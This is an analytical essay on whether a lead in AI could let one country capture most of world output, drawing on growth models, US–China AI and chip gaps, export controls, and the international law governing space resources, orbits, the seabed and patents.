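In Davidson's example, a leader whose economy is 50% larger is about 14 years ahead at today's growth rate of 3%. If both economies follow the same path and output eventually doubles every two years, those 14 years contain seven doublings. The leader's economy is then 128 times as large as the laggard's, and the laggard has less than 1% of the total.

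| Doubling time | 3-month lag | 6-month lag | 2-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 years | 49.9% | 49.7% | 48.8% |
| 2.5 years | 48% | 47% | 36% |
| 1 year | 46% | 41% | 20% |
| 3 months | 33% | 20% | 0.4% |
| 1 month | 11% | 1.5% | less than 0.00001% |

A six-month lag would wipe out most of a laggard's share if output doubled every month, but would reduce it only modestly if output doubled every year. The row for 2.5 years comes from a toy calculation by MacAskill and Moorhouse. New power stations and high-tech factories now take one to three years to build, although Tesla finished its Shanghai factory in ten months. If automated factories could copy themselves in two years, and three-quarters of them did so while the rest made other goods, the stock would double about every two and a half years. At that speed, being six months behind would barely reduce the laggard's share. A lag of months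 would be decisive only if factories copied themselves much faster than anyone builds them today.

When the leader's growth slows, its output doubles fewer times during the lag, and the laggard's share rises back toward half, unless the leader has by then claimed the resources in space.

Finally, L is a lag in output rather than in AI. A state whose best models are six months behind might have more factories and robots than the leader, or it might have so few chips that its economy falls years behind.

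### Trade, suppliers and the fear of being next

Davidson accepts that trade changes the argument, because each country's growth then depends on more than its own size. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it tried to pull ahead alone once everyone had AGI, the other countries could trade with one another and outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output before it can pull ahead of the rest.

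A bloc with a bare majority of world output would take a long time to pull far ahead. If one bloc has 51% and the other 49%, and both follow Davidson's equation, the larger bloc's output has to grow a hundredfold before it is five times the smaller bloc's. The smaller bloc would have grown about twentyfold by then, with plenty of time to copy something from its rival or recruit a new member.

Davidson thinks a lead in AI could raise one country's share of world output well above half. His precedent is Britain, whose share rose eightfold, from about 1% in 1500 to 8% in 1900. The ratio of American output to the rest of the world's is now about 1 to 3. An eightfold increase in that ratio, to 8 to 3, would give the United States a little over 70% of world output. The same calculation for China, which starts at 1 to 4, gives two-thirds.

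This analogy is weak because Britain's rise took four centuries and included the conquest of an empire. Britain also started from a share of 1%, which is easier to multiply by eight than the American side of the ratio, where the same increase would mean outproducing most of the world. Britain never came near half of world output. But the argument about the laggard doesn't depend on this precedent, because the United States and its allies already produce more than half of world output. A laggard outside that bloc could lose its share even if no single country in the bloc ever dominated.

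The leader also depends on foreign suppliers. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), although its American expansion began operating in 2025. TSMC relies on machines from the Dutch company ASML. Davidson replies that a leader with more than half of world output could survive a break in trade. If every country's output fell to a third, the leader would still have more than half of what remained. It could use the threat of a break to negotiate a favourable deal, or it could withdraw from trade gradually. Once output was doubling every few weeks, a temporary loss would soon be trivial.

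That reply works better late in the process than early on. A break would affect countries unequally, and a leader that lost its chip supply might lose what put it ahead. CNAS (2026), an American security think tank, called chip production a binding constraint on the growth of AI computing in 2026 and said additional manufacturing capacity takes years to build. A leader would need to replace its foreign suppliers before it had the explosive growth that makes replacement cheap. But the laggard may be worse off. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts China's exposure to shocks in the chip supply at 2.7 times that of the United States.

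Members of a leading bloc might also hesitate because some of them could be left behind in the same way later. Davidson imagines 100 people with equal shares of the economy. Fifty-one of them could form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, but then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. People who foresaw this might prefer not to start. Davidson thinks a shared ideology could hold such a bloc together, or that a single country could avoid the problem because its government can stop half the economy from breaking away. He also suggests that AI might help countries make binding promises to one another. The single-country answer is the most convincing, but it applies only to a country that has more than half of world output by itself. In an alliance, a small American ally would still have good reason to worry about what would happen to it after China had become irrelevant.

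### Whether the rest of the world could copy the leader

Davidson gives more weight to diffusion than to any of these other objections. Copying a technology is usually easier than discovering it. Japan, South Korea and China all grew much faster than the United States for decades by adopting methods that already existed. AI has spread in the same way. When OpenAI announced o1, a model that works through problems at length before answering, it published a graph of how performance improved with more computation. Davidson thinks the graph alone made similar systems much easier to build. Foreign developers can also train their own models on the answers of a model they buy access to, and a buyer can take a robot or a chip apart to learn how it works.

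A government could try to stop its country's technology from spreading abroad, but it would have to block sales that made the country richer. When an American firm sells a new machine to a German one, both gain, and other German firms also learn something about how to make the machine. That learning lowers the American share of future output, but the seller has no reason to care about this. Davidson therefore expects competition among American firms to spread the technology unless the government intervenes on a very large scale. He suggests that an alliance against authoritarian countries might make such an effort, as might a small group that had seized power.

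Davidson's most original prediction is that most manufacturing after AGI will take place outside the United States, even if the United States has a big lead in AI. If the United States develops AGI first, he argues, it will have a huge supply of cognitive labour, but most of the world's factories, machines and manual workers will be elsewhere. The most profitable use of American AI would be to combine it with them. For example, American systems would tell German workers how to use German machines to build better machines, and eventually robots, which would then build the next generation of robots in Germany.

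Building robots in Germany would not necessarily benefit Germans most. German firms might keep most of the gains if several American companies compete to supply the AI, but a single supplier could charge monopoly prices and take most of the gains itself. American companies could also use their profits to buy the factories. The German government could still tax economic activity in Germany.

A German factory that uses American AI lowers the United States' share of world output, but Russia or China gains only if the technology spreads further. If the United States shares its AI with Germany, Japan and South Korea but keeps it from China, its bloc grows stronger, and China might end up with a smaller share than if the United States had shared it with no one. The laggard's fraction of the frontier, φ, therefore depends on diffusion between the rivals.

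In the comments on the essay, Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, disputed Davidson's view of diffusion. He argued that human engineers reverse-engineer a rival's product at human speed. If superhuman AI made the leader's progress 100 times as fast, these engineers would take about as long as before, and the product would be obsolete when they finished. Some designs would be too complicated for people to understand. Kokotajlo also expected espionage to stop working, because no human employees would hold the important secrets and human spies could not join a workforce of AIs.

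Davidson at first saw no reason why inventing should speed up more than copying. A copier starts with more clues than an inventor, and goods and ideas would also move around the world faster in an economy growing 100 times as fast. It turned out that Davidson had assumed that countries trying to copy the leader would have similarly capable AI, while Kokotajlo had assumed that they would not.

For example, suppose that a product now stays competitive for five years and that a rival needs 18 months to copy it. The rival then has three and a half years to sell its version. If the leader's AI speeds up design a hundredfold, each product stays competitive for only 18 days. The rival's human engineers still need 18 months to copy it, and by then the leader is 30 product generations ahead. If the rival's own AI speeds up copying a hundredfold, it needs only five and a half days, and copying works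 as well as before. If its AI speeds up copying only tenfold, it needs 55 days and remains three generations behind.

The dispute then turned to how long a gap in AI would last and what the leader could do with it. Davidson accepted that six months could be a very long time. If AI research sped up as sharply as in *AI 2027*, he estimated, a six-month lead might be like having 1,000 times as many researchers, each much smarter and thinking four times as fast. German firms that relied on Chinese AI six months behind the American frontier might then copy too slowly to catch up. But he expected the gains from better software to run out eventually, and the followers would then reach roughly the same level. If factories and robots still had years of growth ahead, the followers could close much of the gap.

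Kokotajlo doubted that the two stages would be so separate. He expected the leader's factories to multiply while its AI was still pulling ahead, so it might hold more than half of the world's productive capacity before anyone caught up. He also thought the leader would use that time to slow its rivals' AI projects. Davidson agreed that a leader with more than half of the world's physical capital, weighted by its usefulness for further growth, could outgrow everyone else, but he was less sure that a leader could reach that share before its rivals caught up.

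Davidson puts the world's productive capital at about $400 trillion. A country with a quarter of it would have to triple its stock to match the rest of the world, even if no other country's capital grew. To do this in six months, it would have to double its capital roughly every four months. A company that began with $1 trillion would have to double its capital every month to match the rest of the world in nine months. Davidson would bet against the company, but he now finds such speeds more plausible than he did when he wrote the essay, because the growth would begin with AI well beyond AGI.

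Existing companies could also bargain for a share. Davidson pointed out that ASML, as the only maker of the most advanced chip-making machines, could refuse a bad offer from the leader and wait six months for the runner-up. Kokotajlo replied that superhuman AI could buy the company, hire away its staff or pay its suppliers to work for the leader instead. Davidson thought that rebuilding ASML's production from its suppliers would still take many months. That delay could decide the outcome if the lead lasts only six months, but a leader that kept its monopoly on advanced AI for years could wait ASML out.

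So Kokotajlo is probably right if the lagging state lacks comparable AI, and Davidson is probably right if the state has it. Whether it does depends on how far its own AI trails the leader's, whether it can buy access to the leader's models, and how many chips it has to run them on.

### The gap in 2025 and 2026

The best Chinese models have so far trailed the best American ones by months. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, combines many tests into a single capabilities index. Every model at the frontier of that index from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American, and Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14. Epoch AI estimates a smaller lag of four months on average since January 2026, but this compares the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, with the best closed ones, rather than Chinese models with American ones.

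*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured the same kind of lag on a different index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was at a level that a closed model had first reached 93 days earlier. When Kimi's weights came out a month before, the lag was 64 days. At release, Llama 3.1 405B lagged by 71 days, DeepSeek-R1 by 130 and Amazon's Ergo by 175.

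In the rule above, a seven-month lag leaves the laggard with 40% if output doubles every year and 0.8% if it doubles every month. A 93-day lag leaves it with about 46% in the first case and 11% in the second. These figures are only illustrations, since a lag in AI models is not the same as a lag in output. As in Davidson's equation, a measured lag of a few months can stay the same while the difference in ability grows, if progress speeds up.

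Other measures make the gap look smaller or larger. Stanford HAI concluded that the top Chinese models had almost completely closed the gap with the top American ones. The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) reports a 2.7% difference in performance. A small difference in scores can still mean a lag of several months, because a few points may take months to gain. In Raschka's comparison, a gap of 93 days corresponded to a score of 337 against 368.

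The gap was much wider in hacking. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reported that Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, scored 32.2% overall in a study by British and American government testers, while the top American models averaged 76.2%. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes a test of whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. An average across many subjects can therefore obscure a much larger lag in an important one.

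All these comparisons cover models that the public can use or download. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. In Kokotajlo's scenario, the leader keeps its best AI for itself, so the gap between public models would be a poor measure of its actual lead.

Efforts to stop copying have had mixed results. In the two months before the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro appeared, American companies and security agencies stepped up their campaign against distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one. The Chinese commentator 佘 (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, took the new model as evidence that Chinese progress did not depend on distillation. One release can't establish this, since the model might have been even better without the new defences, but they clearly did not stop China from advancing.

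Computing power is distributed much less evenly than the ability of the best models. Epoch AI estimates from customs and production records that, since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Ownership is slightly more uneven. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* puts Chinese companies' share at just over 5% at the end of 2025, which is falling and is less than the share of any one of the top American cloud companies. If chips were the workers of the new economy, China's share of the workforce would be much smaller than its current share of world output, which is about a fifth.

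If AI labour drives growth, the gap in computing power matters more than the gap between models, because a country that steals or copies the leader's best model can run only as many copies as its chips allow. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter doubles about every nine months, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, so a lagging country has to increase its own supply at that pace just to keep its share.

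American export controls are the closest existing thing to the concerted effort that Davidson describes. Smugglers still get around them. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total computing power, with a plausible range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. But the controls also limit what China can make for itself. Epoch AI expects the Chinese company Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% by 2028 without foreign memory chips. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as China's domestic supply in 2028, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

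The figures depend heavily on what Washington allows. According to *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a Council on Foreign Relations paper, selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. Chipmakers have a strong interest in such sales. Long (2025), in *Decoupling Risks*, estimated that American firms would lose about $77 billion in sales in the first year of a complete break with China. South Korean, European, Taiwanese and Japanese firms would together gain about $62 billion, so US allies would profit from getting round the policy. Davidson predicted this conflict between private gain and a country's share of world output.

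China's position is much stronger in physical production. According to The Next Web's account of the Stanford report, China installs industrial robots at nine times the American rate, although American private investment in AI is 23 times as large as China's. In *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D*, Chan (2026) told a US House committee that Chinese policymakers aim to put AI to wide use rather than to reach AGI. If factories are scarcer than cognitive labour, a state with weaker AI models could still grow faster. Davidson allows for this, saying that China might pass half of world output if it led on AI, especially if superintelligence required a massive industrial build-out.

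AI's effect on growth so far is weak evidence about whether any of this will happen. National economies still grow by a few per cent a year, and no country yet has the self-copying industry the argument depends on. American private investment in AI is $286 billion, or about 1% of American output, and this measures spending rather than what AI has added. The case for explosive growth and the best case against it both rest on theory. Both sides would expect slow growth before robots can replace most manual work, so slow growth today doesn't favour either of them.

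### Tasks that AI does not speed up

Many economists doubt that growth will explode, because output requires many different tasks, and those that AI can't speed up will hold back the rest. A company might design a drug in an afternoon and still have to wait years to learn whether it is safe. It might be able to build a factory in a month but have to wait a year for the permit.

The limit can be severe even if AI speeds up most of the work. Suppose that a fraction s of all work gets m times faster, that the rest stays as slow as before, and that the economy needs the two in fixed proportions. Output then rises by a factor of

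1 / ((1 − s) + s/m)

If AI makes 90% of the work 1,000 times faster, output rises only 9.9-fold. Even infinitely fast AI could not raise it more than tenfold. A laggard that started level with the leader and got no benefit from AI would then still have 9% of their joint output. If AI could speed up only half of the work, the laggard would keep a third. If it could speed up 99%, the laggard would have 1%. The laggard's share therefore depends on whether AI can speed up the last few per cent of tasks, and nobody knows much about those tasks.

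Price changes strengthen the economists' argument. When one industry becomes far more productive, its products get cheaper and people spend a larger share of their income on everything else. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. Agriculture was once one of the largest employers in America, but after enormous productivity gains it now accounts for less than 1% of GDP. If AI did the same to manufacturing and software, the slow tasks would make up most of measured output and largely determine how fast it grew.

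MacAskill and Moorhouse first reply that few tasks would stay slow. Robots could take over manual work just as AI takes over mental work, so s in manufacturing might come very close to 1. Governments would also face great pressure to shorten delays, since a single country that waived its permit requirements could soon have most of the world's industry.

They concede that research that depends on slow or costly experiments, such as drug development and high-energy physics, would advance less than mathematics or computer science. But abundant AI researchers could reuse old data, run simulations and spend the equivalent of millions of years of human work on designing the most informative experiment. They estimate that thinking accounts for about 70% of research effort, and laboratories and equipment for the rest. In their model, raising the rate of technological progress tenfold takes about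 22 times as much research effort, or about 80 times as much thinking if laboratories and equipment cannot grow. They expect AI research capability to grow at least ten-billionfold in the decade after it matches human researchers, far more than the 80-fold increase required.

This answer assumes part of what the economists deny. MacAskill and Moorhouse's equation allows more thinking to make up for any shortage of experiments, though each missing experiment takes more thinking to replace than the last, while the fixed-proportions calculation rules out such substitution. MacAskill and Moorhouse also consider a less favourable model, in which each additional researcher helps much less because the remaining work has to be done in sequence. In that model, ten million times as many researchers would raise technological progress from 1.5% a year to just under 20%, and they admit that the case for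 a tenfold acceleration is then no longer clear.

An acceleration of that size would still transform the world, but it might reduce the laggard's share only slightly. If output grew by 20% a year, it would double about every four years. A laggard six months behind on the same path would have 48% of the joint output, and one two years behind would have 41%. Economists who doubt explosive growth can therefore greatly underestimate future growth and still be right that a short lag in AI does little to reduce the laggard's share.

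MacAskill and Moorhouse also reply that GDP may be the wrong measure. They predict rapid growth in physical production, but cost disease could mean that GDP rises much less. The leader might have nearly all the world's robots and power plants, while services with slow productivity growth kept its GDP to a few times the laggard's. The laggard would then look fairly prosperous in the statistics but have very little capacity to build a solar farm at sea or a mine on an asteroid.

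## What is still unclaimed and what the law lets a first arrival take

A leader needs no permission to build at home, so nobody has to claim or divide that part of the growth frontier. The rest lies outside every border, where rules vary on who may use it, whether users can exclude others, and who can object. The important question for the laggard is whether φ, its fraction of the frontier, depends on how fast it can get there or on an agreement in which it has a say.

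### The Moon, the asteroids and what they contain

The basic law is the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, reprinted in the UN Office for Outer Space Affairs' *United Nations Treaties and Principles on Outer Space*. The United States, Russia and China are all parties. Under Article II, outer space and celestial bodies are "not subject to national appropriation" by claim of sovereignty, use, occupation or any other means. A state therefore gets no title to an asteroid by planting a flag on it or mining there for 50 years.

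Under Article I, however, every state may explore and use space and has free access to all areas of celestial bodies. A state also keeps jurisdiction over the objects it has registered, and landing equipment on a celestial body does not change who owns it. A mining company could therefore own its equipment but not the ground beneath it. No international agency issues licences, but the company would need authorisation from its own government, which is responsible for what its companies do in space.

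The treaty has no clause on who owns ice or metal after a machine has dug it up. Some governments and lawyers compare space to the high seas, where nobody owns the water but a crew owns the fish it catches. Others reply that if a state cannot acquire a celestial body by using it, it also cannot acquire it piece by piece or give its companies a title it lacks. Practice so far favours the fishing analogy. The United States, the Soviet Union and China all brought lunar samples home and treated them as their own without serious objection, though small scientific samples are a weak precedent for a mining industry.

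The disagreement matters most for small bodies, because a company could mine one completely. A rocky asteroid 100 metres across might contain about a million tonnes of material. If extraction is lawful, a company that dug up 1,000 tonnes a day would own all of that material in under three years, even though the ban on appropriation prevents both the company and its government from owning the asteroid itself.

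The United States adopted the more permissive view in a 2015 law. Under the U.S. Code's *National and Commercial Space Programs*, Americans who recover a space resource commercially may own, use and sell it. This right is subject to the international obligations of the United States and covers only what they have obtained, so discovering a deposit does not reserve it. According to an article in The Space Review, the law still leaves the ownership of some resources unclear. Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan later passed similar laws. A national law can settle a dispute between two American companies, but it cannot oblige China to recognise the winner's title.

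The Moon Agreement of 1979 instead describes the Moon's resources as the common heritage of mankind. Its parties promise that when mining is about to become feasible, they will set up an international regime to manage it and share the benefits. Hardly any country with a large space programme has joined. When President Trump rejected the agreement in an executive order in April 2020, only 17 of the 95 members of the UN's space committee had ratified it, and the United States, Russia and China were not among them. Trump also denied that space is a global commons, and told the Secretary of State to object to any attempt to treat the agreement as customary law, which can bind states that never signed a treaty.

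Six months later the United States and seven partners signed NASA's *The Artemis Accords* (2020), a set of principles for the work of civil space agencies. The Accords are a political commitment rather than a treaty. Signatories affirm that extracting resources "does not inherently constitute national appropriation". Uzbekistan became the 77th signatory in October 2026 (Shaw, 2026, *NASA Welcomes Uzbekistan as Newest Artemis Accords Signatory*). Agreement among so many states makes the American interpretation of Article II harder to dismiss, but Russia and China have not signed.

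China has taken a more flexible position, which lets it mine while keeping grounds to object if somebody else takes too much. In a 2024 submission to a UN working group on space resources, its delegation maintained that the ban on appropriation applies to the exploitation of resources, and asked for rules against exploitation that uses them up. But the delegation took no explicit position on whether a miner owns what it extracts, and it listed China's own plans to test the use of lunar resources. This flexibility is sensible for a state that doesn't yet know whether it will lead or lag.

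In *Выступление делегации Российской Федерации по пункту 8*, a May 2025 statement, the Russian delegation urged the international community to do more groundwork before anyone starts full-scale use of space resources.

The working group is supposed to finish a set of recommended principles in 2027, according to UNOOSA's *Working Group on Legal Aspects of Space Resource Activities*. A draft preamble published by UNOOSA has two passages in square brackets, which mark text that the members have not agreed on. One describes space resources as "an integral part of outer space". If states accepted that wording, it would be much easier to argue that Article II bars anyone from owning the resources. The other passage says the principles create no legally binding rights or obligations.

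The UN space committee adopts such principles by consensus, so either the leader or the laggard could block them. But a deadlock helps the leader, because mining can go ahead under the existing treaty while the talks continue. The United Nations' *Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, Legal Subcommittee, 65th session* (2026) shows that the group's officers were still preparing a consolidated draft that year. It also shows that one delegation, which was planning a lasting presence on the Moon, declared that no further binding agreements were needed on the fundamental issues.

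The talks may also leave out sunlight, the largest resource in space. China's delegation wanted the group to concentrate on physical materials such as lunar ice and rock, and suggested that other frameworks could deal with solar energy, orbits and radio frequencies. Such a framework exists for orbits and frequencies but not for solar energy. A state that put solar collectors into orbit around the Sun would own the collectors and could use all the energy they caught, without claiming any territory or extracting anything. Other states would have little basis for complaint unless they had collectors of their own that were being shaded.

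### Safety zones at the lunar south pole

A miner's right to use what it digs up is worth more if it can keep competitors away. Competition for sites may arise soon on the Moon, because many countries want to work in the same small area. *Can we avoid land-grabs on the Moon through physics and geology* (Mehta, 2026) lists American, Chinese, European and joint Indian-Japanese missions planned for within a few degrees of the south pole. All are looking for water ice, which could supply drinking water, oxygen and rocket fuel.

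The Outer Space Treaty gives nobody a right to exclude others, but states must show "due regard" for one another's interests and consult before starting an activity they expect to interfere harmfully with another state's. The Artemis Accords build on this duty with *safety zones*, areas in which an operation, or an accident during it, could reasonably cause harmful interference. The state running the operation announces the zone and explains its size, and other signatories promise to notify that state and coordinate with it before they work there. The zone must have a reasonable scientific or engineering basis, everyone keeps the right of free access, and the zone ends when the operation does.

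These limits are vague, because the Accords set no maximum size for a safety zone and no procedure for settling disputes about what is reasonable. At sea, a state that builds a platform in its own economic zone can normally declare a safety zone of no more than 500 metres around it. A lunar zone with a radius of ten kilometres would cover 400 times the area. A zone that ends only when the operation does could also last indefinitely if the operation is a permanent base.

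On 31 July 2025 Sean Duffy, NASA's acting administrator, signed a directive to speed up work on a nuclear reactor for the Moon. He wanted an American reactor of at least 100 kilowatts ready to launch by the end of 2029. The directive, reproduced in NASA Watch's *Lets do nukes on the moon* (2025), notes that China and Russia have announced plans for a lunar reactor by the mid-2030s. It warns that the first country to place one "could potentially declare a keep-out zone", which could prevent the United States from setting up its planned base.

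The treaty provides for no such keep-out zone, and other states would keep their right of access whatever the first country declared. But a reactor would give its owner an unusually good reason to ask visitors to stay away. Scientific American explains that the duty of due regard could support such a request, because other states should not interfere with sensitive equipment. According to Payload's *NASA wants to hit the accelerator on lunar atomics*, some analysts think a large exclusion zone around a reactor might function as a territorial claim. In practice it probably would, because a state contesting the zone would have to land near a foreign reactor and could be liable for the damage if anything went wrong.

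Duffy was less careful in public, saying of the best part of the Moon that "we want to get there first and claim that for America". NASA later explained that he had meant claiming America's position as the leading country in space, according to *In Moon Race with China, Duffy Wants Fission Surface Power*.

By May 2026 NASA had its own plan for marking out an area. Three or four drones will survey the south polar region and then park at the corners of what NASA calls a "perimeter". *NASA Awards Initial Moon Base Rover and Lander Contracts* (2026) reports that NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, did not fully answer when asked whether this was a safety zone meant only for signatories of the Accords, but said that the United States would respect other countries' equipment and expected them to do the same. Carlos Garcia-Galan, the official in charge of the base, envisions it covering hundreds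 of square miles. In PBS's *NASA shares plans to construct moon base*, he looks forward to saying "we're permanently here and we're not giving it up".

The most desirable area, within one degree of latitude of the Moon's south pole, covers about 2,900 square kilometres. A base of 300 square miles (about 780 square kilometres) lying entirely inside it would take up more than a quarter. The sites that combine ice with long periods of sunlight are much smaller than this area.

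Other states could request consultations or a visit. Article XII of the treaty requires stations on the Moon to be open to representatives of other parties "on a basis of reciprocity", a condition that a lagging state with no station might have trouble meeting. The space lawyer Michelle Hanlon argues in The Harvard Crimson's *Space Law Expert Calls 1967 Treaty Too Vague for Modern Moon Race* (2026) that the treaty is too vague to settle disputes over lunar territory. The state already on the ground can keep working while a dispute is unresolved.

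### Orbits and radio frequencies

Near Earth, states have a much more detailed system for deciding who comes first. Satellites need radio frequencies, and two that use the same frequency in the same part of the sky can interfere with each other. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, keeps the world register of who uses which frequencies in which orbits.

A company cannot apply to the ITU directly, so its government files a description of the planned satellites. The filing date sets the place in the queue, and anyone who files later has to work out with the earlier applicant how to avoid interference. The first applicant has seven years to bring its frequencies into use, and registration then protects them from interference by later systems. The applicant does not own the orbit, but priority can be very valuable when the best frequencies are crowded.

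Applicants have an incentive to file for far more satellites than they can build. Since 2019 the ITU has therefore required large constellations in lower orbits to have 10% of their satellites in place within two years of the end of the seven-year period, half within five years and all within seven. If a constellation misses a deadline, its registered size falls to ten times the number of satellites in orbit at the first deadline, twice the number at the second or the actual number at the last.

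SpaceX's Starlink network shows how much one company can take under these rules. At the start of 2026 it had more than 9,000 working satellites, about two-thirds of all working satellites in orbit, and SpaceX had launched almost all of them in less than seven years. SpaceX took nothing that belonged to anyone else, and no foreign government had a veto. Competitors can still launch, but they have to coordinate their frequencies with Starlink where it filed first and steer around its satellites.

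The newest filings are far larger. In late December 2025 China filed plans with the ITU for two constellations of 96,714 satellites each. In January 2026 SpaceX asked the American regulator for permission to launch up to a million satellites that would work as orbiting data centres.

Under these rules, a lagging state can use a filing this large to delay a leader for some years, but its claim eventually depends on the satellites it has in orbit. China's two constellations would need about 19,300 satellites in place within nine years of filing. According to the Hoover Institution's *Space Power*, China put 217 payloads into orbit in 2023. At that pace it would launch about 2,000 in nine years, a tenth of the number required, even if every payload belonged to the two constellations. China's pace is rising, but it would have to average about ten times the 2023 rate.

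Alongside the queue, the ITU reserves some frequencies and positions in geostationary orbit for every country, whether or not it has a satellite. A satellite in this orbit, about 36,000 kilometres above the equator, stays over the same spot on the ground, which makes positions there valuable. ITU members agreed to the reservation because developing countries feared that rich ones would fill the best positions before poorer countries could launch anything. This is the clearest example in space of states dividing a scarce resource before most of them could use it. But the reserved part is small, and the states that were ahead kept the rest of the orbit open to whoever filed first.

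### The high seas, the seabed and Antarctica

MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of huge solar farms on the high seas. These would fall under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which has about 170 parties. No state may claim sovereignty over the high seas, but every state may build installations there if it has due regard for other users. So a leader could probably cover a large area of ocean with solar panels without owning the water. Other states could object that the panels blocked shipping or fishing, and the objection would get stronger as the farm grew. An international court or tribunal could hear such a dispute between parties to the convention. The United States has never joined, though it accepts most of the convention's rules as customary law.

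Much stricter rules govern the seabed beneath the high seas. Its minerals are the common heritage of mankind, and a company may mine them only with a contract from the International Seabed Authority and a state to sponsor it. For the main type of deposit, nodules rich in nickel, cobalt and manganese, an applicant from a developed country generally has to offer enough seabed for two mines of equal estimated value. The Authority keeps one for developing countries or for its own mining enterprise, so the first company to arrive has to find and survey a site for a latecomer.

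By the end of 2025 the Authority had issued about 30 exploration contracts but approved no commercial mining, because its members had not agreed on the rules and royalties. In April 2025 President Trump ordered American officials to speed up mining permits under a 1980 US law that covers the international seabed. Within days, the American subsidiary of The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, applied to mine nodules in the Pacific between Hawaii and Mexico. China and the head of the Authority objected that this violated international law.

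The 1980 law closely resembles the American law on space resources. The United States disclaims any sovereignty over the seabed but lets its companies own what they bring up. Unlike with space resources, nearly every other country has agreed to a shared regime for the seabed and has promised not to recognise titles acquired outside it. That refusal could hurt a company that needs foreign customers, banks or smelters. The Metals Company, for example, had been working with a smelter in Japan, which is a party to the convention. The refusal would do little to a leader that smelted the nodules and used the metal at home.

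The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 froze the claims that seven countries had made to parts of Antarctica, and a 1991 protocol bans all mineral activity there except scientific research. The United States, Russia and China are parties to both. From 2048, any state with decision-making rights under the treaty can ask for a conference to review the protocol, but states cannot lift the ban without a binding regime for mining. Mining under kilometres of ice has never been profitable, so nobody knows whether states would keep the ban if cheap robot labour changed that.

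### New industries, patents and standards

A patent is the nearest thing to a territorial claim on an industry that doesn't exist yet. It lets an inventor stop others from making, using or selling an invention, usually for 20 years from the date of filing. MacAskill and Moorhouse's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that a leader could file broad patents on an unprecedented scale. If its AI systems invented most of what the world would use over the next century, early filings might cover much of it. Twenty years is also a long time in a fast-growing economy. If output doubled every year, it would grow about a millionfold before the patents expired.

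A patent is valid only in the country that grants it, so the leader would need the laggard's patent office to approve its claims and the laggard's courts to enforce them. The laggard could refuse. In 2022, after Western countries sanctioned it for invading Ukraine, Russia set compensation at zero for patent owners from "unfriendly" countries when the government authorised the use of their inventions without their consent. Courts in the United States and Britain have also ruled that an AI system cannot be the inventor on a patent, which might make it harder to patent inventions with no human contributor, at least until legislators change the law.

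Patents might even help the laggard catch up. An applicant has to describe the invention well enough for a skilled person to reproduce it, and patent offices normally publish the description after 18 months. A leader that wanted to stop its best methods from spreading would do better to keep them secret. Patents would hurt the laggard mostly in other countries' markets. If Germany enforced the leader's patents, the laggard could copy the leader's robots for its own factories but could not sell the copies in Germany.

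Technical standards can have a similar effect. When phone companies agree on how phones and masts communicate, every manufacturer has to follow the design and pay the owners of patents on its essential parts. They usually promise to license these patents on reasonable terms, which limits what they can charge. But once people have built billions of compatible machines, a late competitor with a different design has few buyers. MacAskill and Moorhouse also mention that a leader could use its temporary influence to shape national and international regulation in its favour.

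They add that a leader could, without any new law, buy land for power stations or sign exclusive deals for rare earths and chip materials before the sellers understood how valuable these would become. These resources already have owners, who can refuse to sell. A laggard's government can stop such purchases on its own territory, but it cannot stop other countries from selling.

### Whether the rules would bind the leader

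The rules for these resources differ mainly in how much they reward speed.

| Resource | How a state gets it | Position of a latecomer |
|---|---|---|
| Industry at home | Builds it | No say |
| Sunlight and materials in space | Collects or extracts them, though ownership of materials is disputed | May use what is left and must avoid harmful interference |
| Most orbits and frequencies | Files early and launches on time | Must coordinate with earlier users |
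| Reserved geostationary positions | Receives a national allotment | Keeps its allotment |
| Surface of the high seas | Builds there with due regard for others | May use other waters |
| Seabed minerals | Gets a contract from the Authority | May benefit from reserved sites and shared revenue |
| Antarctic minerals | Cannot get them | Equally excluded |
| Inventions | Files first in each country | Pays, designs around the patent or ignores it at home |

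States have agreed to share the resources of the seabed but have left sunlight and asteroids open. These could eventually be worth far more, and the first arrival has the best legal position on them.

An agreed division would not necessarily help the lagging state, because the result depends on the rule for dividing. Suppose the leader has 95% of the world's capacity to mine in space and the lagging state has the rest. If everyone keeps what they extract, the lagging state gets 5%. If about 190 states divide the resources equally, it gets roughly 0.5%, a tenth of that. If they divide by population, China gets about 17% but Russia gets less than 2%. The Outer Space Treaty requires states to use space "for the benefit and in the interests of all countries", but it has no formula for dividing the benefits.

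No court or police force could make the leader obey these rules. A party can leave the Outer Space Treaty by giving one year's notice. During that year, the leader's economy would double once if output doubled annually, but twelve times if it doubled monthly. At the monthly pace, the leader would have a strong incentive to reinterpret the treaty instead of waiting. It might not need to do either, because the treaty does not limit how much sunlight a state may collect and, if the leader is the United States, it already accepts an interpretation that lets it mine as much as it likes.

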